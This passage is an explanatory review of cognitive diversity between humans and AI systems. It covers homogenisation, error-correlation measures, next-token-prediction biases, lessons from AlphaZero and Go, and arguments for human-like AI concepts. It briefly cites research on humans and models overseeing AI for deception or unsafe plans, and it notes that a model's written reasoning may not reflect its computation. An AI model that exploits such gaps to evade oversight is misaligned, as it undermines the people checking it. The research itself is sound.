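# Cognitive diversity between humans and AI systems: whether to preserve it, and what erodes it

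## What cognitive diversity means and how it is measured

Cognitive diversity is variety in how minds or systems represent a problem, search for answers and draw conclusions. Social scientists developed the idea for human groups, where people who approach a problem differently may together find answers that none of them would have found alone. The idea now also comes up in debates about AI. AI systems may reach their answers differently from people, which could make them useful partners or make them harder to work with. A great many people also now consult the same small number of AI systems, which could make people think more alike.

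Homogenisation is the usual word for that pull. It means a fall, over time or under some influence, in the variety of outputs or reasoning in a population of people, models or both. Monoculture, by contrast, is a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that agree more than independent ones would. A bank that buys the same credit-scoring model as its rivals joins a monoculture immediately, even if nobody's reasoning has changed.

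### Thinking, values and identity

Scott Page, a University of Michigan professor who studies how groups solve problems, distinguished cognitive diversity from identity diversity in an interview for Michigan Alumnus' *Office Hours*. He used cognitive diversity to mean differences in what people know, how they represent and solve problems, and which aspects of a problem they notice. Identity diversity means differences in race, gender, ethnicity, physical ability and similar characteristics. Page calls what a person brings to a problem a "cognitive repertoire" of information, rules of thumb, representations and mental models, according to the Santa Fe Institute's notice of his 2017 book *The Diversity Bonus*. Two people of the same age, sex and birthplace can have very different repertoires, while members of a group that looks diverse may all have learned the same method at the same school.

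Disagreements about values are different from disagreements about facts. Two doctors can agree on the odds of every outcome and still recommend different treatments, because one puts more weight on length of life and the other on comfort. Doctors who want the same thing for the patient can also read a scan differently. Only the scan readings can be scored against a correct answer, so only there can one doctor correct the other's error. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) lists robustness to error and the representation of plural norms or preferences as separate reasons for wanting diversity.

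*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) defines cognitive diversity more broadly, as diversity of language, perspective and reasoning, and counts beliefs and values as part of perspective. Much of its evidence is therefore about people's style or opinions becoming more alike. That evidence matters, but people's opinions could become more alike while their reasoning stays as varied as before.

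### How a language model is made

Most of the current argument concerns language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants. Developers begin with an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Sourati and colleagues point out that much older programs also predicted the next word, by counting how often short runs of words occurred; modern models make such predictions on a vastly larger scale.

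The model writes by drawing a token from its predicted probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. Each step can involve a random draw, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token.

A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of requests with good replies. They then have people compare pairs of answers, fit a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming, the check can supply the score instead.

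Training on rewards makes a model more likely to produce whatever scores best. Even if a hundred different answers to a request would be equally good, the model may give only three or four of them, a narrowing that researchers call mode collapse. Sourati and colleagues report that reinforcement learning has made models more coherent and better at following instructions, but also less varied in style and expression. They hold that next-token prediction still has the most influence on what models do. That judgement rests on work from 2023 and may apply less to models that have since had much more reward training.

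### Person with AI, AI with AI, person with person

The claim that "AI thinks differently" does not specify what AI differs from. Researchers can compare a person with an AI system, one AI system with another, or one person with another, but a result for one of these comparisons is little evidence about the others.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measured how closely people and image-recognition networks agree in which pictures they classify correctly. It used data from ten people who had sorted pictures into sixteen categories after seeing each for a fifth of a second, and ran the networks on the same pictures. One set of 1,280 pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. For these pictures, people agreed with one another at 0.331, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance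 and 1 is a perfect match. ResNet-50, a standard network, agreed with people at 0.068, and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, at 0.066. The two networks agreed with each other at 0.711.

Each network differed from nearly every person but closely matched the other network. A team of people that added ResNet-50 would have gained a member whose mistakes were almost independent of their own, but then adding CORnet-S would have helped very little.

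A recent study of language models found a similar but smaller gap. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 100 moments from recorded mathematics tutoring at which a pupil had gone wrong. Each model had to choose the reason from a list of five or say that the transcript held too little evidence. On the same chance-corrected scale, applied here to the labels themselves, agreement between any two models was between 0.755 and 0.781. Agreement between the models and the final human labels was between 0.524 and 0.597. The two human raters had agreed with each other at 0.588 before they discussed their differences.

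All three models tended to diagnose a gap in the pupil's understanding where the human raters had found a slip in execution or had declined to diagnose anything. In one item, the recording broke off halfway through a pupil's division, and all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap where the raters had withheld a label. A majority vote of the three models agreed with the human labels at 0.568, below the best single model. The study is small, with two raters, and its sample was deliberately weighted toward hard cases. The models may also agree with each other partly because they all used the same 17 worked examples, and because each model's label was a vote over three runs, which removes some of the noise that remains in a rater's single pass.

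Other recent work finds that models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. In the seven where human coders agreed best, their agreement averaged 0.61, and agreement between models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding one old model. In the other seven, human agreement fell to 0.28, and agreement between models and people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which studied everyday reasoning, found that one small model correlated with individual participants as well as they did with each other in 15 of 22 combinations of question type and format. It also found odd failures on single items that recurred across models. How closely models match people evidently depends on the task, and even models that match people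 closely can share failures.

### Measures for items with a right answer

Suppose two sources each answer 100 items and each gets 70 right. If their answers are independent, we would expect both to be right on 49 items (0.7 × 0.7) and both to be wrong on 9 (0.3 × 0.3). Suppose instead that both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 20.

| | Independent | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49 | 60 |
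| Only the first right | 21 | 10 |
| Only the second right | 21 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 20 |
| Agree (both right or both wrong) | 58 | 80 |
| At least one right | 91 | 80 |

Accuracy is 70 per cent everywhere in this table, so the two cases can be distinguished only by their error correlation, the degree to which two sources err on the same items. For right-or-wrong answers, the usual measure is the phi coefficient. When the two accuracies are equal, phi is the share of items both sources get wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were independent, divided by the largest value that difference could take. For the overlapping pair, phi is (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.52. With numerical estimates, error correlation also depends on the direction and size of the errors, since the errors of two forecasters who both overshoot cannot cancel out in an average.

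Chance-corrected agreement, or Cohen's kappa, starts from the items on which the sources agree:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

The observed agreement is 0.80 and the expected agreement 0.58, which gives 0.22 / 0.42, again 0.52. The two figures coincide because the sources are equally accurate. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa in this situation equals the share of answers that the second source would have to copy from the first, with the rest drawn independently, to produce the observed agreement. The overlapping pair therefore behaves as if one source had copied 52 per cent of the other's results, though neither need have copied anything.

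Kappa is harder to interpret when the two sources differ in accuracy. If one source is right on 90 items out of 100 and the other on 60, kappa cannot rise above 0.29, even if the better source gets right everything that the weaker one does. If exactly one source is perfect, kappa is zero whatever the other does. Klein and colleagues also show that the measure is noisy. Even with 400 items, the 95 per cent confidence interval spans about 0.2. When they reanalysed well-known comparisons of vision networks with people, they still found the general gap between humans and machines, but many of the reported differences between networks were not statistically significant.

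Neither phi nor kappa shows why two sources agree. Suppose that 55 of the 100 items are so easy that both sources always get them right, and that on the other 45 each source succeeds one time in three, independently of the other. On average, both will be right on 60 items and both wrong on 20, the same counts as in the overlapping case, even though the sources share only a list of hard questions. Any claim of excess agreement therefore needs a null model, which is an assumption about how much independent sources would agree. Jo and colleagues show that analysts dispute whether the null model should allow for difficulty.

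Right-or-wrong scoring also discards which wrong answer each source gave. When two models both fail a multiple-choice question, choosing the same wrong option is stronger evidence of a common cause than choosing different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. But two models may also match because some wrong options are more plausible than others, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares these matches with a baseline estimated for each question from the remaining models.

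The last row of the table matters most for anyone who wants to combine sources. It shows oracle accuracy, the share of items on which at least one source is right, which is 91 per cent for the independent pair and 80 per cent for the overlapping one. No method of choosing between the two answers can exceed this figure, so the independent pair leaves room for a gain of up to 21 points over either source, and the overlapping pair up to 10. Complementarity is when a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Aggregation gain differs from both because it measures how much more accurate a group's combined answer actually is than its members are on average.

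*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to AI oversight tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. The errors of small committees of people working without AI help correlated with a model's errors at 0.41, while the errors of two models from different developers correlated at 0.60. Pairing people with either model gave an oracle accuracy of 78.1 to 79.1 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent for the two models together.

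The ceiling set by oracle accuracy is easy to overrate. If a source that is right on 70 of 100 true-or-false items is paired with a coin toss, the coin will be right on about half of the 30 items the source missed. Oracle accuracy then rises to about 85, higher than the overlapping pair reached with two competent members. But no one could gain those 15 points without already knowing the answers. Different errors help only when something, such as a confidence rating, an argument or a check, indicates which member to believe on a given item.

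### From outputs to reasoning

Essays, stories and research ideas have no answer key, so researchers often compare them using text embeddings. A program turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar content tend to get similar lists. The average similarity between the lists measures how alike the passages are. The result depends on the embedding program and which features of the text it picks up. Two essays that argue opposite conclusions from the same facts can score as similar because they use the same vocabulary. If a hundred students' essays become more similar by this measure, this shows that their writing has become more alike in some respect, but not necessarily that they think more alike.

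Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems judge the same things to be similar. With twenty animals, for example, people rate how alike the animals are in each of the 190 possible pairs. The model either rates the same pairs, or researchers compare the internal activity that each animal produces in it. The measure is the correlation between the two lists of 190 numbers. A high value indicates that both systems organise the animals in much the same way, though they may still use that organisation quite differently. Similarly, CORnet-S led a benchmark that scores networks partly on how well their internal activity predicts the firing of neurons in primates, yet its mistakes overlapped with people's only slightly more than chance would produce. They fell largely on the same pictures as ResNet-50's mistakes.

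Every measure based on answers is also limited because two systems can reach the same answers in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list through different steps but always return the same result, so comparing their results could not distinguish them. Matching errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient to conclude that two systems share a strategy. For this reason, evidence of difference is usually stronger than evidence of sameness, but low agreement can also be noise, since a tired person or a model that draws its answers at random will not fully agree even with itself. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers more to compare, but that text is also output and may not follow the computation that produced the answer.

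### The positions

Some researchers want AI to keep thinking differently from people, because minds that make different mistakes can correct and extend one another. Others want AI to think more like people, so that people can understand it and work with it. A third group argues that AI models are already becoming more alike, because of how developers train them or the markets they sell in, though some economists reply that competition rewards a firm for being different. These researchers disagree about when differences in thinking improve a group's answers and whether people and AI systems do better together. They also disagree about how alike today's models are, whether using them makes people think alike, and whether a varied population of AI systems is safer than a uniform one.

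## The case for keeping AI thinking different from human thinking

People who want AI to keep thinking differently from humans make two claims. The first is that AI systems think differently because developers build them under different constraints from those that shaped the human mind. The second is that people can use this difference to reach answers they would otherwise miss. The first claim can be true without the second, just as a colleague who makes unusual mistakes is different but may not be helpful.

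### Different limits, different minds

Arguments for the first claim usually start from what people cannot do. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that limited time, computation and communication give structure to the problems human minds have to solve, and he derives much of what seems distinctive about human intelligence from these three limits.

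People learn quickly because their time is limited. They have one lifetime, so they must pick up a new word or rule from a few examples. Limited computation explains why they split problems into parts. A brain can keep only a handful of things in mind at once, so a cook planning a dinner works out one dish and then the next. Limited communication explains teaching and culture. People can't copy what they have learned straight into another head, so they have to convey it through speech, writing or demonstration, and each generation keeps part of what it receives and adds to it.

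None of these limits binds an AI system in the same way. AlphaGo Zero, a program the AI company DeepMind described in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. Developers can also give a system more processors, and once they have trained it, they can make a thousand copies that each have everything the original learned. AI systems do have other limits, such as the cost of electricity and the amount of text they can take in at once, but different solutions work best under those limits.

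The argument applies whether a mind runs on neurons or chips. It implies that a machine with a child's few years of experience, a small working memory and no way to copy itself would think more like a person. Only experiments can show how much human and machine thinking differ on a given task.

### Traces of next-word prediction

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, including Griffiths, 2023) uses this way of thinking to make predictions about language models. Its method comes partly from biology, where knowing what problem an animal has to solve helps predict what it will be good at. Clark's nutcracker, for example, hides thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which relies much less on hidden food. A language model's main problem in training is to predict the next word of internet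 text, so McCoy and colleagues expected a model to be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

Bayes' rule helps to show why:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the prompt, and the second measures how common that answer is in text generally. Suppose a model has to count a list of 29 letters. If it counted perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every number except 29, and it would not matter that people write "30" far more often. But if its count is unreliable, the fit might be 0.6 for 29 and 0.4 for 30. If "30" is also five times as common, 30 scores 2.0 (0.4 × 5) and 29 scores 0.6 (0.6 × 1), so the wrong answer is more probable.

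GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, failed in just this way. The counting figures below come from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from McCoy and colleagues.

| Task for GPT-4 | Probable case | Accuracy | Improbable case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the letters in a list | 30 letters | 97% | 29 letters | 17% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is a likely sentence | 97% | Answer is an unlikely word sequence | 53% |
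| Decode a simple cipher | Answer is a likely sentence | 51% | Answer is an unlikely word sequence | 13% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 appears online over 100 times as often as a shift of 12, though the two are equally hard to undo. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but from a shift of 12 it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who can undo one shift can undo the other, and their mistakes usually leave a garbled word rather than a fluent sentence about something else.

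In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with rewards to work through problems before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. The accuracy gap between common and rare versions of a task nearly vanished, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by having o1 sort words that all began with the letter i. On two tasks, o1 was about equally accurate on both versions but still produced far more hidden reasoning for the rare one.

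Later cipher tests show the same pattern. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) gave GPT-4o cipher texts in ordinary English words with the simplest instructions. It got 82 per cent right at a shift of 3, the best-known version, but 40 per cent at a shift of 6 and 34 per cent at 9. With nonsense words it never scored above 20 per cent. Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorised examples, which is consistent with it doing better on what is common in its training text.

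In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models from Google and Meta a task with no right answer. They showed the models random strings of letters and asked which alphabet shift had produced them. All 26 shifts are equally plausible for a random string, so an unbiased system would spread its probability evenly. All three models favored some shifts over others, each in its own pattern.

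It is hard to know how much of this applies to the best systems of late 2026. The models in these tests are old or small, and a current system can write a short program that decodes any shift, a remedy that McCoy and colleagues suggested. They also say that a complete account has to cover every kind of training a model receives, so the effects should change as developers add more reward training. The general claim that training shapes how a system works is better supported than claims about any particular effect. An assistant that cannot shift letters by 12 benefits nobody, so any case for keeping AI thinking different has to rest on other differences.

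### What people might gain

The best-known argument is an analogy with aviation. Engineers took inspiration from birds, but aeroplanes do not flap their wings. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025), a conference paper from Cambridge, asks whether intelligence might likewise work without human mechanisms. If so, designers who insist on imitating people could be giving up performance. The paper recommends human-like understanding where people have to interpret a system or work with it, and designs not bound by biology elsewhere.

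The comparison between aeroplanes and birds shows that copying is unnecessary, but not that difference itself is a benefit. Aeroplanes are valuable because they carry people across oceans, and they would be just as valuable if they flapped their wings. Anyone claiming that difference itself is a benefit has to name something that people get from it.

Edge's short essay *Another Kind Of Diversity* imagines "Close AIs", which think more or less as people do, and "Far AIs", which think in ways people cannot fathom. Close AIs could help people directly, while people could learn from Far AIs just by watching them. Philosophers have long disputed whether mathematical concepts exist independently of us or are tools that people made for their own purposes. If a machine with very different concepts, working on very different problems, arrived at the same mathematics, that would count against the view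 that people made it up. The essay therefore proposes putting some AIs on the moon or at the bottom of ocean trenches and letting them educate themselves without human contact. Isolation is essential to the test because language models learn mathematics from our textbooks, so their use of it is no evidence either way.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a related case in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, also for Edge. He thinks the most important thing about thinking machines is that they will think differently from us, and that people may need other kinds of intelligence to solve puzzles such as dark matter and quantum gravity. This is a hope, and he doesn't explain how other kinds of intelligence would solve them. Nobody knows whether those puzzles are hard because of how human minds work or because the decisive experiments are out of reach.

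The economist Erik Brynjolfsson gives a more practical reason in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that when employers adopt machines that can substitute for people, workers lose bargaining power, and wealth and political influence concentrate among the machines' owners. Workers keep a claim on the proceeds if the machines instead do things people cannot, because this makes human work more valuable. He adds that imitation limits progress. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the day, Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and tunics with very little labour, but no vaccines, jet engines or computers.

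Brynjolfsson's distinction, however, is about what machines can do, not how they think. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did sums. Electronic calculators replaced those people, though they work nothing like a human mind. Conversely, a system that reasons much like a doctor could still mostly help doctors if there were far more patients than doctors could see. So *The Turing Trap* is a good argument for building machines with abilities that people lack. It supports making machines think differently only to the extent that this gives them those abilities.

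### Hypotheses that people would miss

The two most plausibly go together in science. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how, in 1986, Don Swanson connected research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, through findings on blood viscosity in both fields. The hypothesis was implicit in print, but no publication had directly linked the oil to the disorder. No one can read everything, and researchers in one field had little reason to follow the other, so a machine's advantage here is only that it can read both.

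In a 2023 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Jamshid Sourati and James Evans built a model that used both the content of papers and information about which scientists worked on what to estimate which discoveries were within researchers' reach. Adding the information about scientists improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400 per cent over models that used research content alone. They then used the method to look for "alien" hypotheses, which were scientifically promising but which few researchers were placed to think of. Such hypotheses are hard to check, because the fewer researchers who are placed to think of one, the less likely it is that anyone has run the experiment. The system has to model human thinking closely in order to avoid it, so its difference from people is a deliberate part of its design.

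King's group built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast, then chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them. He argues that cognitive diversity among such AI scientists has to be designed, because models that learn from the scientific literature adopt its assumptions. If a thousand agents have all read the same journals, they may all fail to challenge an assumption that the whole field shares.

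Early results support his view. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) found that AI-written theories clustered around a common core, while people's theories varied more and included outliers that the AI ones lacked. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked 12 leading models from four developers to propose hypotheses that would extend existing papers. Consulting several models added little variety over asking one model repeatedly. People supplied most of the variety in this setting, so a laboratory that replaced half its staff with AI might have fewer ideas to choose from. However, an outlying theory may be a bad one, and the first paper acknowledges this limitation of its measure.

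Several groups have suggested ways to build this variety into AI systems. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) proposes communities of models in which some take creative leaps and others filter the results, with incentives that reward uncorrelated hypotheses. It also says developers could build models from the ground up to reason in fundamentally different ways. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) would use markets in scientific ideas to direct resources towards work that departs from the consensus, though it notes that researchers disagree about how serious the risk of a cognitive monoculture in science is. The research system in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) instructs each AI agent to periodically list up to three technical assumptions that all the agents rely on without question, then challenge at least one of them by experiment.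 Such instructions add almost no expense, but an agent that shares an assumption may not recognise it as one. Training models differently would be a more fundamental change, but much more expensive.

### Lessons from chess and Go

The best evidence that people can learn something new from a machine comes from board games. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, was given only the rules of chess and no human games, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. In a study first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero had learned ideas about chess that people lacked, and whether people could learn them.

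The researchers looked for these ideas in AlphaZero's internal activity. AlphaZero compares lines of play when it chooses a move, and they searched for directions in its activity that separated the lines it chose from the lines it rejected. Each direction was a candidate concept, which then had to meet two requirements. It had to be teachable, meaning a second network could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones. It also had to be novel, meaning it captured something in AlphaZero's own games that was much less present in games between strong human players.

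In the final stage, four grandmasters looked for the best move in a set of positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions built on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the second set. Four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. Still, it is remarkable that people who have spent their lives on chess could learn anything from an hour or two with a machine's examples.

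A study of Go has a much larger sample but a less controlled design. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and programs of similar strength later became widely available. In a 2023 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each move with alternatives, generating 58 billion hypothetical positions. Human play improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made moves absent from earlier recorded games more often, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

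Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore. Part of the effect could also be copying. A professional who sees a move on a computer at home and is the first to play it in a tournament has made a novel move by this measure. A program also scored the play, so anyone who learned to play more like a program would score better. The chess study has the same problem, because it counted AlphaZero's choice as the right answer. This is less of a worry in these games than elsewhere, because such programs beat every human player and so their evaluations have been tested in play. Medicine and politics offer no such record of wins to show that a machine's unfamiliar idea is better.

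### Unfamiliar ideas in mathematics

Mathematics would be a good place to look next because, like chess, it has a standard of correctness that does not depend on who had the idea. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It also reports that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao worked together, using AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. Neither success alone shows that a machine produced an idea foreign to mathematicians, because a new result may come from a familiar method.

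Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would, and that anyone can look at the chain of thought the company released. But OpenAI released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. If the original approached the problem in an unhuman way, the experts may well have translated it into terms their colleagues would recognise.

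Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, thinks the models mostly do "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning. His laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text and found that it did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Bubeck, the enthusiast, describes the machine as human-like, while Kambhampati, the critic, thinks it reaches its answers in a different way. But on Kambhampati's account it still draws on human writing, so it could produce a proof that no person had assembled without including any step a mathematician would find strange.

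### Another mind, or our own library

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that language models are a way for people to draw on information that other people have gathered, as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies are, rather than intelligent agents in the making. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but nobody thinks the market has a mind of its own. If language models are similar, someone who consults one is drawing on the condensed knowledge of a great many people, and it is a mistake to call the model a different kind of mind.

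Some evidence on model behaviour favours this reading. Ku and colleagues list errors that language models share with people. For any two events, their separate probabilities should add up to the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. People's estimates break this rule systematically, and GPT-4's broke it in a similar pattern. People also tend to accept an argument as valid when they like its conclusion, and models show the same bias. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) adds that neural networks now behave much as people do on tests that psychologists once took as evidence that human thought follows symbolic rules. It suggests that both may approximate the same ideal solution to a problem, whatever their internal processes.

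McCoy and colleagues have a good reply to this. Psychologists designed those tests around human abilities and weaknesses, so the tests can find what models share with people but can detect almost none of the weaknesses that people don't have. For example, no psychologist had thought to check whether someone can count to 30 but not to 29. Shared biases show that human and AI thinking overlap, but we can learn little from them about where the two differ.

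The cultural reading weakens the practical case less than it may seem to. Swanson's fish oil hypothesis came entirely from human publications, yet it was new. Evans helped write both the *Science* article and the work on alien hypotheses, and the two are consistent because a technology built from human writing can be used to explore the gaps in that writing. Shi and colleagues also found that people and models did not fail on all the same items in their oversight tasks.

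The stronger version of the case, which treats AI systems as artificial aliens whose thinking is unlike ours, is harder to support for language models. The best evidence for it comes from AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and got a clear result at the end of each game. A language model starts from what people have written. Post-training with automatic checks, in mathematics and programming, is closer to self-play because a method can earn its reward whether or not any person would have thought of it. This training may move models away from human ways of thinking in those fields. History and ethics have no such check, so a model's ideas there are likely to stay closer to ours.

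### Is variety valuable in itself?

The arguments so far concern the instrumental value of difference, meaning the benefits it brings: stronger moves, new hypotheses, bargaining power, and perhaps safety, if a varied population of AI systems is less likely to fail all at once. A world with many kinds of mind might also be better in itself, even if its inhabitants got no more answers right. Edge's essay ends by saying that diversity is better for everyone, which sounds like this second view, but the reasons it gives are all benefits to people.

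Support for the second view comes mostly from older philosophy. Thomas Aquinas held that although an angel is better than a stone, a universe that contains angels and other things is better than one with angels alone. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person on Earth, who sets about destroying every other living thing before he dies. He harms no other human being, yet to many people what he does seems plainly wrong. We can construct a similar case for minds by imagining two futures whose inhabitants are equally happy and know equally much. In the first everybody thinks the same way, while the second has thousands of ways of thinking. Anyone who prefers the second future, and is sure they are not counting on some hidden advantage, has reason to believe they value variety for its own sake.

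It is hard to be sure that variety is valuable in itself. We know that uniform crops fail together and that uniform committees talk themselves into mistakes, and we cannot easily set this knowledge aside when we are told to. Routley's case may also show only that each living thing matters, with no extra value in there being many kinds. And some new kinds of mind would be terrible, such as the first to delight in cruelty, so variety could at most be one good among others. If Farrell and his co-authors are right that language models are not minds, then a new kind of language model adds no new kind of mind, though it might add something like what a new language or musical tradition adds.

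The two views would lead to different recommendations if one system, used everywhere, gave better answers than any mixture of systems and people. Someone who valued difference only for its results would then have no reason to keep it, but someone who valued it for its own sake would still want to keep some of the mixture, and would have to say how many more wrong answers they would accept to do so.

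## The case for making AI think more like people

Other researchers want AI to form concepts and generalise from experience much as people do. They don't want it to copy human limits such as fatigue and forgetfulness, and many also hope it will do things people cannot. Their aim differs from the one Brynjolfsson criticises on economic grounds, because a machine can share a nurse's concepts without replacing the nurse. Griffiths, whose account of human limits supports the case for difference, has also co-written much of the work behind the case for likeness. Supporters think likeness would help machines learn faster, cooperate better or behave more safely, but these benefits need different kinds of likeness.

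### Learning from a few examples

The oldest argument is that people can learn from few examples. Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that people can do this because they build models of what causes what, while the neural networks of the time mostly learned to recognise patterns. Someone who sees a new two-wheeled vehicle once can pick out its parts and guess what they are for. They can then recognise another one, explain how it works or sketch a variant. Language models have since narrowed the gap. They can often pick up a task from two or three examples in a request, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

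What people or AI systems learn from an example depends on the concepts they already have. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist watching a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. Both know the materials well, but the alchemist thinks about them very differently and so learns little from the experiment. This argument supports giving AI systems human concepts only where those concepts are accurate. Sucholutsky and Griffiths accept this limit and say that in protein folding or drug design, a system should match the underlying physical laws rather than human concepts.

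### Working with a partner

An AI system that works as a partner has to know what its user knows and means. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) calls such a system a "thought partner". The user would also understand the system, and both would share enough knowledge of the world to talk about the same things. A programming assistant that only completes lines can write correct code for the wrong purpose. A thought partner would work out what the programmer was trying to build and what they did not yet know. Collins and colleagues want developers to build in an explicit model of the user's goals, beliefs and limits, which the system updates as the user acts. They expect such understanding to be brittle if it merely emerges from training on human text.

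An AI can model how a person thinks without thinking the same way, just as a good teacher can predict that a child will add a half and a third and get two fifths, without making that mistake herself. Collins and colleagues also want AI partners that complement human limitations, and on this point they agree with those who want AI to think differently from people.

Some resemblance between human and AI thinking seems to help communication. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), 480 people learned categories from machine teachers. They generally learned more from a teacher that judged similarity between items as they did. A teacher that made no errors but had a representational alignment of 0.3 with its students did about as well as one with an error rate of 40 per cent and an alignment of 0.8. The researchers varied the error rates after the experiment,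 and the pattern was less clear when the categories were arranged in a way people did not expect. Still, people can evidently learn less from an accurate explanation in unfamiliar terms than from a less accurate one in terms they already use.

### Predicting, instructing and checking

The safety argument starts from the fact that instructions rely on concepts. A rule against harming pets is useless to a system that groups animals by the colour of the background. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in systems that infer what people want from their actions. Suppose a woman takes the long way home because she doesn't know about a shortcut. An observer who assumes she knows about it will conclude that she likes the long route. The paper shows that neglecting such differences leads to systematic errors about people's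 values, and that a system can reduce these errors by inferring a person's concepts and values together.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested a related idea in simulation. The idea is that a robot scolded for stealing sweets should infer that it must not do worse things of the same kind, without having to try each one. The simulated agents chose repeatedly among ten actions drawn from a set of fifty and received a reward based on human ratings of the chosen action. Agents that judged the similarity of actions more as people do learned the ratings faster and took fewer harmful actions while learning. This is good evidence that human-like concepts make values easier to learn, though a system can understand people's values without sharing them. Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but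 not sufficient.

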